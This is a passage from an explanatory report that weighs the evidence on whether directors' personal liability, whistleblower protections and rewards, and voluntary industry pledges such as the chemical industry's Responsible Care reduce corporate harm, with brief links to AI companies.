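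Shen and colleagues compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces, in the same industries, owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Before the ruling, injury rates in the two groups had moved together. Afterwards, the Delaware companies' workplaces had 0.636 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers relative to the comparison group, a drop of about 8% of the average rate. Severe injuries, which led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, fell by 0.615, or 10.5%. The overall reduction is about as large as the 9% that Levine and colleagues found for random inspections in California, but the evidence is weaker because the companies affected by the ruling were not chosen at random.

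Every affected company was incorporated in Delaware, so anything else that changed for Delaware companies in 2009 could distort the result. The most obvious possibility is the financial crisis, but Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how profits, share returns or employment growth changed around it. They also found a larger improvement at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board. The ruling changed the most for these companies, so the result is less likely to be a coincidence.

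Employers reported the injury figures, as in the inspection studies. They could have hidden minor injuries, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because almost all of the fall was in severe injuries.

Other researchers have studied laws that make directors harder to sue. Between 1989 and 2015, about half the American states adopted universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they can bring a derivative suit. Directors who would be defendants usually refuse, and judges tend to accept the refusal. Wang (2021), in *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*, found that workplace safety worsened after states adopted these laws, especially at poorly governed companies and in industries with few union members. A finance journal later published the work as *Shareholder litigation and workplace safety* (Gong, Guo and Wang, 2023).

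*The Boeing Lesson* (Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30 years of product recalls and found that companies in states with universal demand laws were almost 30% less likely to announce one. The result held after the researchers controlled for improvements in product quality, which could also reduce recalls. The companies also waited about 50% longer to announce the recalls they did make (*Sue me if you can*, The Conversation), a delay that better products wouldn't explain. Recalls are a precaution and don't measure harm, so the study can't show how many more people got hurt.

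A basic challenge for all research on universal demand laws is that the laws may not have reduced derivative suits. Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, reported on a study in which she and her colleagues found no significant effect on these suits from 1996 to 2015. Such suits were rare in these states before and after the laws passed, and some states don't enforce the requirement. One of her co-authors, Dain Donelson, had himself argued from the Nevada data that liability improves management.

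Managers might still have felt safer, regardless of how many suits were filed. Toynbee's team looked for changes in accounting, disclosure, pay and governance that could result, but the findings shifted with small changes in method, and several outcomes had begun to change before the laws took effect. The team's data start seven years after Georgia adopted the first such law, so they can't establish what the earliest laws did. But the challenge is serious enough that the recall and workplace findings are better treated as suggestive, and the *Gantler* study as the main evidence that personal liability can reduce injuries.

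### Boeing after the 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. Before filing, they used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 600,000 pages, according to *Litigation as a Tool for Achieving ESG Goals*, by the investors' law firm Labaton. In 2021 a judge let the claim against the directors proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, much as in *Marchand*.

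The directors settled for $237.5 million according to Labaton, or $225 million according to The Conversation. This was a large sum for such a case, but their insurers paid it, so the directors did not lose their own money. The settlement also required aerospace and safety expertise on the board.

Prosecutors mainly pursued the company. In January 2021 they agreed to drop a charge of conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator if Boeing kept to the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement for three years. Boeing agreed to strengthen its compliance programme and pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Muilenburg paid $1 million that year to settle the securities regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting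 wrongdoing.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. In May 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. After a new settlement, he dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request.

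Boeing's case shows that a large settlement, a criminal fine and new expertise on the board may fail to prevent a basic manufacturing error, but we can't tell from one company's history what would have happened without the penalties. The case is also a poor test of personal liability in the strict sense, because shareholders and insurers bore nearly all the cost.

### Defensive managers and reluctant directors

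Critics of personal liability argue that it makes managers protect themselves instead of the public. Research on universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue, offers some support for this. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed significantly more after the laws took effect, which suggests that fear of suits had kept them quiet. Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation Rights and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that share prices became less likely to crash, and linked this to managers holding back bad news less often.

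However, finance chiefs who didn't sit on the board began to disclose bad news earlier after the *Gantler* ruling made them liable, according to research cited by Shen and colleagues. Liability may encourage silence when executives expect to be sued over optimistic forecasts, but earlier disclosure when they expect to be sued over concealment.

Liability may also discourage experiments. Lin, Liu and Manso (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies spent more on research and produced more valuable patents after universal demand laws reduced litigation risk. But Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that insiders' share trades also became more profitable, with more selling before bad earnings news. *Shareholder litigation rights and ESG controversies* (2022) reports that environmental, social and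 governance controversies fell by 41% when litigation risk fell, supposedly because managers who are less exposed to lawsuits avoid contentious activities. That drop fits poorly with more research and riskier trading, but it may be compatible with fewer recalls, since a company that keeps quiet about a defect also avoids a controversy. Toynbee's challenge applies to these findings as much as to those that favour liability.

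Companies say that liability drives good directors away. Eldar quotes Warrantech, which moved from Delaware to Nevada and told shareholders in 2005 that qualified people might otherwise refuse to serve. The board was asking for its own protection, so its claim needs independent support. Bennett and colleagues found that after Nevada's 2017 law, directors attended fewer meetings, held more outside commitments, were less often independent of management and left in greater numbers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

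The threat that companies will leave is better supported, because they can choose another state's law without moving their offices. In 2025 Delaware, Nevada and Texas all changed their statutes to give directors and officers more protection from shareholder suits (Nossaman, *Delaware, Nevada or Texas*, 2025). Barzuza argues in *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026) that Nevada has effectively closed off such suits, because shareholders must plead intentional wrongdoing but can't get the internal records that would reveal it. The Boeing shareholders had relied on access to such records. Federal duties such as Sarbanes-Oxley certification are harder to escape, because they apply to a listed company wherever it is incorporated.

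## Do whistleblower protection and rewards reduce wrongdoing?

Authorities can only punish a breach they know about, and employees are often the first to know. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, exposed 7%. These figures cover only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows who might have revealed the rest.

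A whistleblower law can produce more reports, more proven cases or less wrongdoing, and one of these can change without the others. Reports may rise because employees complain about minor matters. Good tips may lead to no extra cases if the regulator has too few investigators. If the law deters companies from breaking the rules, reports may eventually fall. So the number of tips is a poor measure of whether companies behave better.

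### How protection, awards and hotlines work

An American employer can dismiss most workers without giving a reason, but anti-retaliation laws make exceptions. Government guidance for employers, *Safety and Health*, lists firing, blacklisting, threats and the denial of benefits as forms of retaliation. An employee who wins a claim can usually get the job back with lost pay, and sometimes damages. But several federal safety and environmental statutes allow only 30 to 180 days to file, according to the National Law Review. The employee also can't bring a claim until the retaliation has happened, and then has to prove the reason for it.

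The largest American award scheme is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for overbilling. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) explain in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case, which typically takes about two years. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the department joins and 25–30% if it doesn't. A proven fraud of $10 million could therefore bring in $30 million, and the whistleblower would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million of it.

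An internal hotline passes reports to the company's own managers, who can either fix a problem before it becomes a legal case or conceal it. A European Union directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up such a channel, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

Fear of losing their jobs is only one reason employees stay silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, add that many don't know about the regulators' programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate a tip. Job protection and rewards do little to solve those problems.

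### Do awards produce more cases, and better ones?

Health care provides a rough test of awards because the government pays many of the bills, so whistleblowers can often seek awards under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for health care's heavy regulation and the possibility that its companies have fewer layers of management. But their sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers across all industries, and industries differ in other ways that the study could not adjust for.

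Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample of more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. They used three appeals court rulings that made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the United States but not others. The courts choose the panels of judges for these cases at random, so the rulings come close to a natural experiment. Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected courts. The Justice Department investigated the new cases for longer. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement.

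If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless claims, those shares should have fallen. But some of the increase in settlements may reflect easier bargaining instead of stronger evidence, because one of the rulings stopped the Justice Department from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined.

Whistleblowers may also help regulators win larger penalties. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Wilde and colleagues, 2017) found that penalties for companies and employees were higher in cases that involved a whistleblower. But employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway.

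### Do companies behave better?

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, followed companies after an employee made an allegation against them. He used government records of retaliation cases from 2003 to 2010, according to Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, a summary by a law firm with a whistleblower practice. Compared with similar companies, the accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years after the year of the allegation. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde attributes this to complaints warning managers that regulators may look more closely.

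POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* notes that the accused companies had been significantly more likely than others to misreport before the allegation. This suggests that many complaints had substance. It also weakens the evidence that whistleblowing deters misconduct, because some of the later improvement may only have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

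Wilde's study concerns specific deterrence. Researchers have used the SEC's award programme to study whether the prospect of a whistleblower restrains companies that nobody has accused. The programme began in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, it covered almost all listed companies at once, which left few unaffected companies for comparison. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used older state laws to identify a comparison group. In some states, people could already earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company if the state's pension fund had invested in it. Dodd-Frank should have changed less for these companies than for the rest.

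The companies without earlier exposure improved more. Their F-scores, which estimate the risk of fraud from a company's published accounts, fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*. In a second study, Wiedman and Zhu also found that the programme deterred aggressive accounting, as they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). It is encouraging that the two studies agree, but F-scores measure risk rather than actual frauds, and managers could make their accounts look more ordinary while hiding a fraud better. Pension funds also choose their investments, so the companies in Berger and Lee's two groups may have differed in other ways.

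*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) found that after the first leak of customer data from banks in tax havens, deposits suddenly left the havens and the market value of banks known to assist tax evaders fell sharply because of the leak. Banks with no known ties to evasion lost no market value. Later leaks had smaller effects. Customers clearly became more afraid of exposure, but they may have moved their deposits without paying the tax they owed.

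The largest estimates come from Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and disabled people. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied four groups of successful False Claims Act cases, covering dozens of lawsuits against hundreds of defendants. For each group, he compared Medicare's spending on the treatment in question with spending on a weighted mix of similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. Because spending on a fraudulently billed treatment tends to follow an unusual path, he also used comparison treatments whose spending had followed a similar path in other years, shifting the timing to match.

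Leder-Luis estimated that the cases saved Medicare $18.9 billion in the five years after whistleblowers filed them, net of any increase in substitute treatments. The settlements came to $1.9 billion. The ratio of savings to settlements varied widely between the four groups and averaged 6.8. He put the federal government's total spending on whistleblower litigation in 2018 at less than $108.5 million.

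These savings are too large to dismiss, but they come from some of the biggest successful cases, and a typical lawsuit would save much less. The comparison also takes the False Claims Act as given, so it can't show how much fraud there would be without it. It can't separate the effect of the whistleblower's information from that of the penalty that followed either, and each might have achieved little without the other.

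Lower spending could also mean that doctors stopped giving some patients treatment they needed. Leder-Luis checked this for kyphoplasty, a procedure for fractures of the spine, and found no evidence of harm. He also cites research finding that enforcement of the act reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices. Patients spared an unnecessary operation benefit physically as well as financially.

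### Does protection work without a reward?

Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who report fraud at listed companies, but it doesn't pay them. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 official decisions from the first three years of this protection. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, an investigation by OSHA, the workplace safety agency. On appeal, 6.5% won. Moberly found that officials had disadvantaged employees by interpreting the law narrowly and sometimes misapplying it. However, some of the losing claims were no doubt weak, and the win rates leave out employees who settled.

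Dyck and colleagues also looked for an effect of Sarbanes-Oxley and found none. The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after the act. The number of employees who came forward may not have fallen, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which reduced the combined share of everyone else. The researchers suggest that a protected job is worth little to someone whose colleagues shun them, or whose employer goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

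Awards compensate whistleblowers for this damage rather than trying to prevent it. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' income was $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, even ten years later. They could expect an award of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than twenty years. But fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most people who file one probably lose income and receive nothing.

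Other research suggests that effective protection could matter a great deal. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety, even though nobody paid them to report, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was strongest at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. An abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. This estimate extrapolates from partial compensation to complete protection, which no law has achieved.

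### Injuries and deaths

Most of the evidence on whistleblowing concerns fraud, where there are financial records to follow and a court can calculate what the company owes. An employee who reports a dangerous practice before anyone gets hurt may save lives, but the state may recover no money from which to pay an award. The findings on awards may therefore not apply to safety in factories or at AI companies. The evidence for protecting whistleblowers is better here, because researchers have linked protection to fewer injuries and deaths.

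*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studies US state court rulings, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, that let workers sue if an employer fired them in violation of public policy, for example for claiming injury compensation or blowing the whistle. Fifteen states had adopted this rule by 1980 and 42 by 1990, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had it with changes in states that did not.

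Injury rates fell by 11–13% after a state adopted the exception. The drop began the following year and lasted several years. Johnson and colleagues first measured injuries by counting OSHA inspections that followed a serious accident, which could miss accidents that employers concealed. When they used a separate count of workplace deaths, the estimate was almost the same. Deaths outside work did not change with the exception, so a general trend towards safer living is unlikely to explain the drop.

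Results from routine inspections support the claim that employers took more care. Outside construction, the violations inspectors found became 13.5% less serious in the most complete version of the analysis. The safety gains were also larger where workers had a union, which could explain their rights and help them use those rights.

The exception protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, and the study can't separate their effects. A compensation claim raises the employer's insurance premium, which gives the employer a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody contacts a regulator. State legislatures also passed separate laws to protect each activity. The whistleblower laws seemed to reduce injuries, but the estimates were unstable, and the compensation laws had no effect on average.

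The size of the penalty helps explain why the courts' exception achieved more. It allowed workers to claim punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed the lost wages. The legislatures' laws also reduced injuries more where they allowed such damages. By contrast, an employer that violates the main federal ban on retaliation against workers who complain to OSHA faces no fine. Punitive damages generally go to the worker, so they penalise the employer and also give the worker something close to an award. The study therefore supports protection backed by penalties that employers have reason to fear much more than it supports a ban on retaliation by itself.

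Injuries can also rise when workers become afraid to complain. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, examined Secure Communities, an American immigration enforcement programme that started in different counties at different times. After it began, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers, while injuries increased. The researchers think employers put less effort into safety because they expected fewer complaints. The programme was unrelated to safety rules, so an earlier change in workplace hazards does not easily explain the increase, although the programme may have affected these workers in other ways.

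An earlier draft, Grittner and Johnson (2020), found that more dangerous workplaces generally have more complaints, but that where many workers are Hispanic, more dangerous workplaces have fewer. A regulator that inspects only where people complain may therefore miss some of the workers at greatest risk.

### False reports and bypassed hotlines

Critics say awards turn employees into paid informants. Mondaq's *New whistleblower rules encourage a nation of paid informants* questions whether money distorts what people report. The low settlement rate under the False Claims Act gives the critics some support, since it means that most lawsuits lack either merit or strong enough evidence. But Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than in other industries, counting a suit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or the company settled for less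 than $3 million. If awards encouraged baseless accusations, we would expect the share to be larger in health care.

Employees may also wait for a fraud to grow so that their reward will be larger. Berger and Lee explain that the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects, and only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that knowing about Dodd-Frank appeared to make people more inclined to delay. Some participants were confused about whether the threshold applied to the fraud or to the sanctions. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and real whistleblowers have reasons to hurry. Under the False Claims Act, for instance, a person who waits may lose the claim to a colleague who files first.

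Companies worry that awards will lead employees to skip the internal hotline and go straight to the government. In their study of the three court rulings, Dey and colleagues found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) put that proportion at only half. They also found that companies with weak governance were less likely to investigate and that their employees were less likely to report internally. Employees at such companies may be right to bypass the hotline.

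According to the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, companies ignored most internal complaints, investigated only 6% and tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases. They fired more than a third of the employees who complained. These figures can't show how hotlines usually work, because they come from the whistleblowers' own accounts and leave out every company that avoided a lawsuit by fixing the problem.

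*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) avoided this bias by analysing nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that a high number of reports suggests that management is trying to deal with problems early.

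Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a correlation can't show that hotlines reduce lawsuits. Welch himself wrote in Security Magazine that companies with busier hotlines are also more profitable and productive, so well-run companies may simply have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. The European directive's 50-employee threshold could provide a natural experiment.

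### When punishment hides mistakes

Whistleblower laws are written for cases where the person who reports is not the person at fault. But a pilot who misreads an altitude may be the only witness to the mistake, and the threat of punishment gives the pilot a reason to keep quiet.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. The crew had told United, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names.

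Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, though the FAA may still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. So the system limits punishment only for unintentional mistakes, which penalties deter least because pilots don't choose to make them.

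A small extension of Becker's formula for the expected penalty shows why this can work. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 and the FAA has a 2% chance of discovering the mistake on its own. Without the waiver, a pilot who stays silent expects to lose $200, while one who reports the mistake loses $10,000. Doubling the penalty doubles both figures, which makes silence even more attractive. With the waiver, a pilot who reports loses nothing and one who stays silent still expects to lose $200, so a heavier penalty gives pilots more reason to report. The waiver has value to pilots only because the FAA can still punish those who don't report.

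Penalties are therefore most likely to suppress safety information when the authorities depend on people to report their own unintended mistakes. They suppress less when a colleague, a customer or an instrument can reveal the breach. The coal mine safety directors who confided in friendly inspectors fall between these two cases, because they could get into trouble themselves over hazards that head office had neglected.

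The evidence that non-punitive reporting prevents accidents is weaker than its reputation suggests. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, and the whole country got the reporting system at once, so there is no comparison group. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how many mistakes pilots make, because filing is voluntary. Pilots have the most reason to file when they think someone noticed the mistake, so the system may collect many errors the FAA could have discovered anyway and miss some that only the pilot knows about.

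## Do voluntary pledges and public pressure change what companies do?

In 1989 the American chemical industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care, which, unlike the aviation reporting system, carried almost no penalties. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. No company could repair the industry's reputation alone, so the industry's trade association required all its members to join the programme.

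Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and a company could in theory satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

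### Did members pollute less?

Supporters of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules, argue that companies can influence each other without formal penalties. A chief executive who has to show his peers a poor record may be embarrassed into improving it, and engineers can copy what works at other companies. Sceptics expect careless companies to join to improve their reputation and leave the expensive work to others, which researchers call symbolic self-regulation. Membership may even protect these companies, because it makes them harder for outsiders to distinguish from careful ones.

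King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than others in their sectors. After the programme started, members improved more slowly relative to their sectors than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming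 that membership did harm and more confident that it had not helped.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, the programme could have led non-members to pollute less, which would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members. In the same way, a fine that frightens neighbouring mills can look useless when fined mills are compared with unfined ones.

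The companies' reasons for joining also complicate the comparison. Firms that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help, in which case members would have improved slowly even if the programme was useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for instance, may make Dow Chemical more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. Differences in pollution linked to such influences are therefore more likely to come from membership itself. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up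 its other plants.

With this correction, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier working paper, the same researchers found no change in pollution per employee on average, and an increase of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis. In that paper's uncorrected figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell faster among members (11.8% a year) than among non-members (2.6%). But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms generally improve faster, perhaps because they haven't yet made the cheap improvements. It is reasonable to conclude that the pledge produced no detectable reduction in pollution,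 but the claim that it increased pollution depends much more on the statistical method.

### Why the same pledge may have prevented accidents

The result for accidents was much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Such accidents are harder to conceal than emissions, which companies report themselves. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction.

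When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, their estimate was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents prevented a year per 100 plants. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100, so the smaller estimate implies a reduction of roughly 30%. That would still be larger than the effect of random inspections on injuries in California, but matching can adjust only for differences that the researchers could observe.

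There are good reasons to distrust the larger estimate. In the slides, it is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual standard, and there is no significant effect on fatal accidents. The model's estimates also contradict each other. It predicts that without the programme, there would be 4.31 accidents a year in total per 100 member plants, but 6.70 of the kinds the codes were most likely to prevent, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. With only 304 accidents in the data, the model evidently can't measure the size of the effect well.

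The larger estimate also assumes that legal pressure to cut air pollution did not itself prevent accidents. Some companies had to reduce certain hazardous air pollutants anyway, so the programme's pollution code cost them less and they were more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran make this assumption because filters and incinerators don't stop explosions and a different agency polices workplace safety. But if pressure from one regulator makes managers more careful in general, the method wrongly attributes the resulting fall in accidents to the pledge.

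If the benefit was real, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain why it did not extend to pollution. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and some of the improvement requires only senior managers' attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and discuss them with their peers at regional meetings. Workers also have a reason to cooperate, because they want to avoid injury. But reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the register, so a company might get nothing in return for buying it.

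If this explanation is right, a pledge works best when it reminds managers to do something that is already profitable. The law also contributed, because a company that expects to pay for an explosion gains more from preventing one. This is why Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recommend using self-regulation alongside regulation rather than in place of it.

### Did outside certification help?

The obvious remedy for unchecked promises is outside verification. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox's research by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, all members had to obtain third-party certification.

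King welcomed the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argued that successful programmes often have third parties check compliance, and use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

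Later research found no clear benefit from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

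These results weaken the idea that outside checks are enough to turn a vague promise into cleaner plants. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without requiring it to pollute less. But the results don't prove that certification was useless. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large sample may miss a moderate effect, and if the original programme had already prevented many accidents, certification had fewer left to prevent.

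### When a pledge has a regulator behind it

The chemical industry's association had long aimed to avoid regulation. According to King and Lenox, its founders wanted to protect members from harmful government rules, and it remained committed to keeping outsiders from intervening. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study in which Givel argues, based on once-confidential documents, that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation.

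A credible threat of binding rules if voluntary action fails can lead companies to make real improvements, or to do just enough to look responsible. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, so an individual company may prefer to let the others do the work.

Suppose new rules would cost a medium-sized company $10 million, and a voluntary programme reduces the chance of those rules from 50% to 20%. The programme is worth $3 million to the company. But if the company's own clean-up would cost $2 million and reduce the chance of regulation by only one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to it, the company does better to sign the pledge and change nothing. A much larger company that would lose $500 million from the rules gains $5 million from the same one-point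 reduction, so it has good reason to pay for the clean-up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe theoretical work in which Dawson and Segerson similarly predict that enough companies may reduce pollution to keep a programme credible even though others contribute nothing. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such companies in the chemical industry, they could attribute reductions to Responsible Care at only a small group of plants, while a much larger group polluted significantly more.

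If the large company in the example cleans up, we can't credit persuasion alone, because its good record doesn't show what it would do if the government ruled out legislation. The same problem applies to the pledges AI companies have made while governments were considering laws.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies act on their commitments to self-regulate, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

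These findings are compatible, because a manager can know that inspectors visit often without being ordered to choose between a promise and a penalty. A manager who signs freely may take the promise more seriously than one who signs under direct threat, who may do only enough to end the threat. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Selection could also explain part of the difference, because regulators are more likely to threaten facilities that were already resisting them.

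Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This limits how useful pledges can be, since the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep them. They concluded that self-regulation can make use of companies' willingness to behave well, but can't replace enforcement.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging case, though again with a regulator in the background. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses its members' plants. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a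 shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so being careful was cheaper for each of them. Rees had no comparison group, so his study is more useful for understanding how the scheme worked than for measuring its effect.

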